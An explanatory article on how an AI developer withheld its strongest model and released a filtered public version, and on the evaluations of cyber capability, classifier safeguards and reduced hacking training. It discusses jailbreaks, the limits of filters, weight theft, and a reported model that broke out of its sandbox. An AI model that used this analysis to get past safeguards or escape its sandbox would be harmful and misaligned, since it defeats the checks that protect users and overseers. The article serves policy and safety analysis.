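# Restricting the strongest AI model and releasing a safer version: methods, reasons and evidence of protection

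## What it means to restrict one model and release a safer one

Some developers of artificial intelligence limit their most capable model to a small group of vetted users and give everyone else a version that should be less dangerous. The clearest example is from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released one new model as two products. It made Claude Fable 5 available to the general public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives Anthropic's strongest models to organisations defending widely used software. The two products cost the same, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same underlying weights. A spokesperson told Semafor that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

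A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Two products with the same weights therefore have the same knowledge and skill. Most of this knowledge and skill comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns language, facts and programming from very large collections of data. Developers then train the model further to make it a usable assistant. This later work includes safety training, which changes the weights to teach the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous, without changing the model's weights.

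A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which may be safety training, classifiers or both. Developers report jailbreak tests in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's system cards and announcements, so they are the company's measurements of products it sells, but outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested some of the same models.

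### Three kinds of pair

Developers have paired a restricted model with a safer public version in at least three ways, which differ mainly in what a person gets after breaking through the public version's defences.

The oldest method is to release a smaller model of the same design. In February 2019, OpenAI put the weights of a small version of its text generator GPT-2 online for anyone to download and held back the largest version. A smaller model is worse at nearly everything, so the public loses useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. But the protection does not depend on a filter, which anyone running a downloaded model could leave out. It lasts until somebody trains a larger model.

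A developer can also train the public version separately and try to keep it weak only at dangerous tasks. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026 while withholding a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities. In July it released Opus 5, which it deliberately did not train on cyber tasks. In both cases, the hope was that the public model would be nearly as good as the restricted one at ordinary work but much weaker at hacking. This is difficult because general programming skill carries over to hacking. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model still improved substantially on cyber tasks. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but stayed well behind at exploiting them.

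The June 2026 pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share the same weights, but Fable 5 runs behind filters. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or a few other subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Most users therefore give up very little, but anyone who gets past the filters can use Mythos 5's full capabilities, including the dangerous ones.

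Actual products mix these designs. Opus 4.7 came with blocking classifiers in addition to any capabilities that training had removed. Opus 5 also has classifiers, and vetted companies and researchers can use a version with fewer security restrictions. Opus 5 is therefore both a weaker alternative to Mythos 5 and the more restricted of its own two versions. Fable 5 uses Anthropic's strongest model of that month for requests such as reorganising a large body of code, but it sends requests for help with an attack to Opus 4.8, another model that Anthropic chose not to train on cyber tasks. The value of the filter therefore depends partly on how weak Opus 4.8 is.

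### Four claims behind the word "safer"

A developer who calls a public version safer may mean that the model cannot do a dangerous task, that it will not, that a safeguard stops it, or that only approved people can ask. The differences show when a user asks for a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of the computer running it. This request is dual use because defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, while attackers write them to break in.

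To show that a model *cannot* write the exploit, a developer has to switch off every safeguard and try hard to make the model succeed. One of Anthropic's tests comes close to this. Its testers gave each model crashes from Firefox 147, an older release of the web browser, in 50 categories with five attempts at each. An attempt counted as a full success if the model's code read a secret and copied it to another place, which requires real control of the program. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine without the outer defences that normally surround it, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't show how often each could break into a real browser.

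Fable 5 has Mythos 5's weights, so the result shows that it can write exploits. It is roughly right to say that Opus 4.8 cannot, although about one attempt in eleven succeeded and many of the failures got partway. But this applies only to writing exploits. On CyberGym, a test where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus 4.8 completed 78.1% of 1,507 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 83.8%. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore has to name the task, since these two models are nearly level at reproducing flaws but a factor of ten apart at the next step of an attack.

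The reliability of a low score also depends on how hard the testers tried to get a higher one. On ExploitBench, which divides writing an exploit into 16 measurable steps, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 steps without intervention and 10.75 when the testing software prompted it to continue after stopping early. This trivial intervention produced a small gain, but an attacker with better tools or the means to train a model further might gain much more. A developer needs to test for such gains before saying that a model is incapable.

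Whether a model *will not* write the exploit depends on its safety training. The right way to test this is to leave the safety training in place, remove the classifiers and count refusals, first for plain requests and then under rewording, long conversations and jailbreaks. Interpreting the count requires running the same tasks on a copy of the model without any safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions that the company keeps such copies internally and calls them helpful-only versions. If the helpful-only version completes a task that the finished model declines, the difference is one of willingness. If both fail, the refusals added no protection on that task.

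In the June pair, refusal seems to provide little of the protection against exploit writing. Anthropic ran the Firefox test on the version of Mythos 5 that its vetted security partners receive, which includes safety training, and the model wrote the exploits. Safety training matters more when a request is openly malicious. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models did, while still helping with dual-use security work. This behaviour is sensible but limited, because the same code can serve both purposes. A user with a harmful aim has good reason to call it defensive, and the model usually has no way to check.

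Anthropic's case for Fable 5 rests instead on the claim that safeguards stop the model. When the company ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards in place, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. An ordinary user who asks Fable 5 for an exploit will almost certainly not get one from it. But nobody tried to evade the safeguards in this test, or in the cyber tests that Anthropic charted at launch, in which Fable 5 made no progress at all. Supporting the claim also requires a catch rate against people who do try, which is much harder to measure because it depends on their skill and patience.

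An evaluation of the safeguards also needs to measure when they block a user, because what the user has already obtained by then matters as much as whether the block happens. The ExploitBench flags came after an average of 27 turns out of a permitted 300, where a turn is one exchange in the model's work on the task.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user gets only the help that Opus 4.8 can and will give under its own safeguards. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic judged that Fable 5 gives an attacker no advantage over Opus 4.8 and did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. This reasoning is sound as long as the classifiers work, but if they fail, the relevant figure rises from 8.8% to 88.4%.

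Tests of Mythos 5 can't show whether *only approved people can ask* it for help. The evidence has to come from how the developer controls access: whom it admits and on what proof, whether it checks what they do, and whether a thief could take over an account or copy the weights. Discussing biology in the June card, Anthropic writes that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It adds that it does not believe such states are currently making this a priority. Stealing the weights would also give the thief the model's exploit-writing ability.

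Customers without direct access to the restricted model can still benefit from its skill at finding flaws. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and proposes repairs for a person to review, and Anthropic offers the product to every customer on its Enterprise plan. Preventing misuse by these customers depends less on vetting them than on whether the product is designed to block requests for exploits.

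### The releases of 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because it considered all existing safeguards insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but it released a public model of the same class nine weeks later. It has been slower to change which model answers blocked cybersecurity requests. By November, blocked biology requests to the newest Fable went to Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5 is more capable at hacking, so using the older model limits the help a blocked user receives.

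- 7 April: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appears, and only a limited group of partners gets the model.
- 16 April: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, a date confirmed in VPN Central's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with stronger coding and new cyber safeguards*.
- 28 May: Anthropic (2026) publishes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, soon to be Fable 5's fallback.
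- 9 June: Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends access to both after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.
- 1 July: Access returns.
- 24 July: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 to everyone.
- 1 September: Fable 5.1 goes to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.
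- 9 November: Anthropic announces the next pair, again one underlying model, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

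## The argument for withholding the strongest model

Withholding a model denies something useful to everyone outside the vetted group, so a developer needs a reason for it. Anthropic's reasoning for withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 comes down to four premises:

1. The model gives attackers abilities they lack.
2. A delay lets defenders repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar model.
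3. Meanwhile, the developer can try out safeguards on a weaker public model.
4. The delay is long enough for the repairs and the trials to matter.

If all four hold, the developer should restrict the strongest model now and release a safer version later. If attackers gain nothing new from the model, the developer has no reason to wait, and if repairs are slow, waiting mostly postpones the harm. The length of the delay depends on when rival developers release comparable models. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to 12 months.

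### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, reasoned similarly in 2019 about GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. In its 14 February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding back the full model because of concern about malicious uses. It released four sizes that year, with 124 million parameters (another name for weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November.

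*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to study how people used each size before releasing the next. It also hoped that the public would become more sceptical of what they read in the meantime.

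OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model after nine months, arguing in part that the last increase in size added little. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported with the release, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The company also monitored public forums and found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone was writing the code. However, OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.

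The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle whether withholding the model helped, because one would expect it both if the delay prevented harm and if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe the most capable groups, such as those working for states. OpenAI also lost control of the timing. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results without OpenAI's release.

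Critics at the time objected to OpenAI's manner as well as its decision. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold most of the model but warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. Others accused the company of generating hype. A former OpenAI intern who discussed that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) was still shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote, after failing to find one plausible sentence from a similar system in 2016. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) presented the case for full release because that side had received little careful thought, without claiming to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

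The early releases of GPT-2 were safer only because they were smaller. OpenAI had not trained them to refuse harmful requests, and anyone could download the weights and train them further, as the Middlebury researchers did. OpenAI could therefore use the staged release to learn how people used weaker models, but not to test safeguards. It released the full model without safeguards too. Testing safeguards on a weaker model, so that the strongest one can later be released with them, was new in 2026.

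### What Mythos Preview could do

*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings at under $20,000.

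Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models was largest at writing exploits. In an early version of the Firefox 147 test, Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On ExploitBench, which academic researchers built from 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process for 21 of them. Only one other model on the scoreboard managed this, for two flaws and with the help of proprietary software. Anthropic ran the Claude models on this test, and the researchers verified the results. The gap was much narrower at reproducing known flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

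The most relevant evidence for the argument about attackers may be an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues. They write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. Skilled attackers could already write exploits, so much of the added danger comes from people who could not. But these engineers were using their own company's tools, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how often such requests failed.

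The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation, which is stronger evidence because the institute doesn't sell the model. It began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute ran each model five times and let it use up to 50 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

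Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts and never reached the machinery. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, which the institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

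These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The institute could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network. The finding still supports the claim that attackers would gain something from the model, since many organisations have weak defences, but it suggests a smaller gain than the claims about every major operating system do.

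### Whether smaller models could do the same

Within days, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a competitor with its own system for finding and repairing flaws, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already available to everyone. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main achievements. The results on the OpenBSD flaw were more mixed. One small model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, while another classified the code as robust.

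Critics replied that Fort's test had removed the hardest part of the task. Commenters in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real job is to find the needle in the haystack. When a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, it still reported a flaw. A model that reports flaws as readily in safe code as in unsafe code has not shown that it can find them. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and they raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

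AISLE answered the point about searching with a second experiment. Its *System Over Model* describes a tool that works through an entire codebase and found the same FreeBSD flaw with small models, without anyone choosing the code for them. A blogger, clearbluejar, then reran the tool on about 50 files with two freely available models. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that the models found the flaw on some runs but not others, and that the tool raised so many false alarms that the flaw was hard to pick out. So cheap models can find at least some of what Mythos Preview found, provided that someone builds good software around them and sorts the results.

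The objection is weaker for exploits. Fort's models could discuss how to attack the FreeBSD flaw, and some suggested plausible approaches, but he didn't test whether they worked. None found the method Mythos Preview had used to fit a long attack into a small space. Fort thought such inventive engineering might be what set Mythos Preview apart, though he expected the gap to narrow once smaller models had proper tools. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them.

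The first premise still holds in a narrower form. Mythos Preview gave attackers a large advantage at writing exploits and a smaller one at finding flaws. This narrower premise fits a policy of releasing a weaker public model. Defenders spend most of their effort on finding, confirming and repairing flaws, as Fort points out, and seldom need a full exploit. A public model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly would give defenders much of what they need.

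### The charge of marketing

Anthropic faced a stronger version of the suspicion that OpenAI had faced in 2019, because it was selling access to the model it called dangerous. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an unnamed industry figure with access to Project Glasswing said that some of the company's public statements were exaggerated and that nobody could make the model hack critical systems with a single command. He thought the model was simply better at coding than the previous generation. The article presents the warnings as a way for Anthropic to look like the responsible company among its rivals. Anthropic replied that fixing flaws takes time and that Project Glasswing provides that time.

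The industry figure's description of the model as "just" a better programmer is fairly close to Anthropic's own account. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking abilities, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Better programming can also make a model much better at hacking. The institute's tests make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't rule out exaggeration, and Anthropic could profit from the warning even if it is true.

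A better-founded complaint is that Anthropic has released too little evidence. The security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the repair figures, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the company's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic had a good reason for some of this secrecy, since more than 99% of the flaws it had found by April were still unrepaired and describing them would have helped attackers. As a partial answer, it published cryptographic hashes for many of them. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document, and it lets readers check later that nobody has altered the document. It can prove that Anthropic had written up a finding by a certain date, but readers cannot judge from it whether the flaw is serious or even real.

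Later checks suggest that Anthropic's model overrated the seriousness of its findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the model's ratings with those of the affected software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The two samples differ, and maintainers may have reasons to play a flaw down. Still, the headline counts of "high- or critical-severity" flaws are probably too high when they rest on the model's own ratings.

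### How much the defenders repaired

Anthropic's delay is meant to give defenders the model first, to help them through a dangerous transition in which attackers may have the advantage. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually, and they compare Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them.

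The project began with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic announced on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join. Anthropic's earlier update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

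Mozilla's result is the clearest support for the second premise because it includes repairs as well as discoveries. The update doesn't give a total number of repairs for the partners as a group. It reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into its latest release and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, but these figures don't show how many of the ten thousand flaws remained.

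There is more evidence from open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

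Anthropic also keeps a public count of reported flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects on 22 May, of which 97, or 6%, had known patches. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, of which 629, or 12%, had known patches. The share with known patches had doubled, but the number without them had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

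In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of repairs. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before it publishes details. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overwhelmed, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, the 90 days had passed for flaws reported by 22 May, so the first explanation no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, some 970 of them would still have had no known patch.

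Some of the unrepaired flaws will be false alarms, since the November count includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. Garrity found 245 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 fixed ones. He also noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger. He cites the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings and could confirm only one as a security flaw.

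However, a patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation. Mythos Preview was good at attacking flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched. Carlini and colleagues describe one such exploit that took the model half a day and cost under $1,000. People who are slow to update can therefore be exposed after a patch is published, so defenders need enough time to distribute the patch as well as write it.

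Companies repairing their own code moved much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers, they used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was over 20 times the 97 repairs made in open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. But the result also weakens the claim that defenders needed the restricted model. Many of them were short of people to make repairs, and a stronger model for finding flaws makes that shortage worse.

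The second premise depends mostly on whether defenders repaired the particular flaws that attackers would later have found. Nobody has measured this overlap directly, but Garrity notes a hint that it exists. In 18 cases, someone had already patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so different people do find the same flaws. Attackers may find them too, which makes the repairs more valuable and the backlog more worrying.

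The backlog also creates a risk of theft, because the longer the flaws go unrepaired, the more a thief would gain from the list. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project, and adds that the incentive to steal Anthropic's model weights had risen sharply. Withholding the model keeps both away from ordinary criminals but concentrates them in one place.

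### Trying out safeguards on Opus 4.7

In April, Anthropic said it planned to launch new safeguards "with an upcoming Claude Opus model", so that it could improve them on a model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. Nine days later it released Opus 4.7 with the new classifiers. Anthropic wrote that lessons from real use would help it work towards a general release of Mythos-class models.

Trying a classifier on a weaker model first is useful because real customers send requests that no tester would think of. The developer can learn how often the classifier blocks honest work and then adjust it. If an attacker gets through, the damage is smaller because the model is weaker. But a skilled attacker has little reason to spend weeks getting past the classifier on a model that writes exploits badly, so the trial may not include the people who would attack hardest once the classifier protected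 a stronger model.

In its May update, five weeks into the trial, Anthropic said little about what it had learned and gave no figures for blocked requests, false alarms or successful evasions. Cheng and colleagues wrote on the same day that the company's programme for verified security professionals, which exempts them from some safeguards, had allowed Anthropic to block suspicious requests from everyone else more aggressively. Anthropic still believed, as it had in April, that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview.

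Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5. The two decisions are compatible, because the May update had promised a general release "in the near future", once far stronger safeguards were ready. But it set no target for repairs. By its latest count, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, so the public release had to rely on the new filters for protection that the repairs did not yet provide.

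## Training public models to be weaker at cyberattacks

Anthropic has tried two ways of making a public model weaker at hacking. It tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, and it left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Opus 5, which it has since followed with Opus 5.5. Either approach would be valuable if it worked, because no jailbreak can bring out a skill the model lacks.

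### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic mentioned its experiment with "differentially" reducing hacking ability only once in the launch announcement for Opus 4.7, in a parenthesis. That is, it tried to lower this ability while leaving the others, above all programming, as intact as possible. The system card adds little detail. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation, the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. Anthropic wrote that it had expected this because it had tried to reduce the ability.

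Neither passage explains the method. Anthropic may have filtered security material out of the training data, trained the model to forget particular knowledge (known as unlearning), or done something else. It didn't disclose at what stage of training it intervened, which skills it targeted, how far scores fell or whether programming ability suffered. It said it had tried to reduce the model's cyber capabilities, but not that it had succeeded. Some press reports went further. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* ran under a headline saying Anthropic had "toned down" the model, and The Decoder wrote that the company "deliberately throttles" the model's cyber capabilities. Six weeks later, Anthropic didn't say in the cyber chapter of the Opus 4.8 card whether it had repeated the experiment.

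Anthropic wrote that any hacking skill in Opus 5 probably comes from general improvement. Leaving cyber tasks out of training is a milder measure than actively reducing a model's hacking ability, because it only removes practice. It is also unclear which tasks count as cyber tasks. Tracing a crash to its cause is routine programming, but a model that learns to do it also learns much of what an attacker needs.

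### What the tests measure

Anthropic has mostly used four tests to compare these models, and they differ in how much of an attack they leave to the model.

CyberGym comes closest to testing whether a model can find flaws, but it gives the model a description of roughly what to look for, which makes the task easier than searching without help.

OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built and named after a Google project that tests open-source software, gives the model no such hint. The model starts from one of about 830 places where a program accepts input, in 228 projects, and must both find a flaw and exploit it. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that reveals a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, with three grades in between.

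In the Firefox 147 test, the testers give the model a collection of crashes, so it does not have to find them itself. It must work out which ones it can use and build an exploit. It earns half marks for controlling a register (a small store inside the processor), which is a useful step towards running its own code.

ExploitBench also starts from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model receives the patch that repairs each one. Software then checks which of the 16 steps the model has completed. It repeats successful attempts with the engine's memory arranged differently, so that a model can't pass by reusing a memory address that happened to work once.

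The table below uses figures from Anthropic's (2026) cards for Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned off its blocking safeguards for all these tests, except for Opus 4.6, which never had any. Where figures differ between cards, the table uses the later one. The ExploitBench scores come from the version of the test that prompts a model to continue if it stops early.

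| Model | CyberGym: flaws reproduced | OSS-Fuzz: targets with any crash | OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | Firefox 147: at least partial control | Firefox 147: full exploits | ExploitBench: average steps out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74% | not reported | not reported | about 23% | 0.8% | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | not reported | 0 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3.66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 38.5% | 0 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 5.56 |
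| Opus 5 | not run | 79.4% | 4 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 10.14 |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 76.7% | 12 | 86.8% | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 80.0% | 13 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 10.80 |

Opus 5 has no CyberGym score because Anthropic retired the test, judging that the best models were scoring too close to the maximum. Anthropic's June statement that Opus 4.8 scored on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets is probably a mistake. In May, Anthropic gave 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model failed, and the July card is consistent with the May statement.

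Small differences in the table mean little, because scores also depend on the test settings. *Section 3*, an online guide to the Mythos Preview card, lists Opus 4.6's original CyberGym score as 67%. Anthropic changed the settings to bring out more of the model's ability, which raised the score to 74% and cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to nine. Opus 4.7's rate of partial control in the Firefox test fell from 45.2% in the April card to 35.2% in the May card.

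Another weakness of the Firefox test is that most of the full exploits came from very few flaws. When Anthropic removed the two easiest, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to the guide's page *Firefox 147*. It still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's lead was therefore real, but a full-exploit rate of 70% or 88% mainly measures how reliably a model exploits a couple of easy flaws. Anthropic did not publish this breakdown in its Firefox results for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.

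### Whether the reduction worked in Opus 4.7

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld, is not evidence that training made Opus 4.7 weaker at cyberattacks. Mythos Preview scored ten points higher on CyberGym and was about 60 times as likely to complete a Firefox exploit. But Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic reported no reduction in cyber capabilities, trailed Mythos Preview by almost the same margin. It produced two full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, and Opus 4.7 produced three. Anthropic also described Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, and a model that is worse at most things will usually be worse at hacking too.

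A more useful question is whether Opus 4.7 improved as much over Opus 4.6 at hacking as it did at programming. It clearly improved at programming. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026) reports a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, nearly 10% higher than its predecessor's. The Opus 4.7 card also gives results for all three models on five open-ended AI research tasks, and Opus 4.7 scored between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on every one. In one task, the models had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. Opus 4.6 passed 65.8% of the complex tests, Opus 4.7 passed 71.1% and Mythos Preview passed 77.2%, so Opus 4.7 closed nearly half the gap between the other two.

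On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 closed none of the gap. If its score had risen in proportion to the compiler result, it would have reached about 78% instead of 73%. That estimate is rough, and on another of the five tasks, speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 4.7 closed only a quarter of the gap. Still, a successful reduction in hacking ability would produce this pattern of rising programming scores and level hacking scores. The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar when it tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 on a simulated company network. Neither Opus model completed the attack, but Opus 4.6 got through more steps.

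Other results are less consistent with a reduction. In the April Firefox results, Opus 4.7 reached partial control in 45.2% of attempts, up from 22.8% for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic was trying to hold back exploit writing, the model still became much better at an early stage of it. The low rate of full exploits is weak evidence for or against a reduction, because Opus 4.6's rate was already close to zero.

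Opus 4.7's hacking scores may also have stayed level because the model was only a small upgrade. *Claude Opus 4.7*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, scores the model at 157, one point above Opus 4.6, on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Anthropic's own version of the index places Opus 4.7 almost exactly on the trend of its earlier models, so any reduction in its hacking ability did no visible damage to its overall ability.

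Anthropic's filters had a far more obvious effect, cutting Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%. With the filters on, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 scored any points on the Firefox test. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi concluded that the classifiers mattered most and that Opus 4.7 was a trial run for Mythos.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether the reduction worked, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction. Both versions would start from the same pretrained model and train on the same other data for the same length of time. Testers would then switch off the safeguards and give both the same hacking and programming tests. If the reduced version did worse at hacking and equally well at programming, the difference could be attributed to the reduction. If it did worse at both, the reduction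 would have weakened the model more generally.

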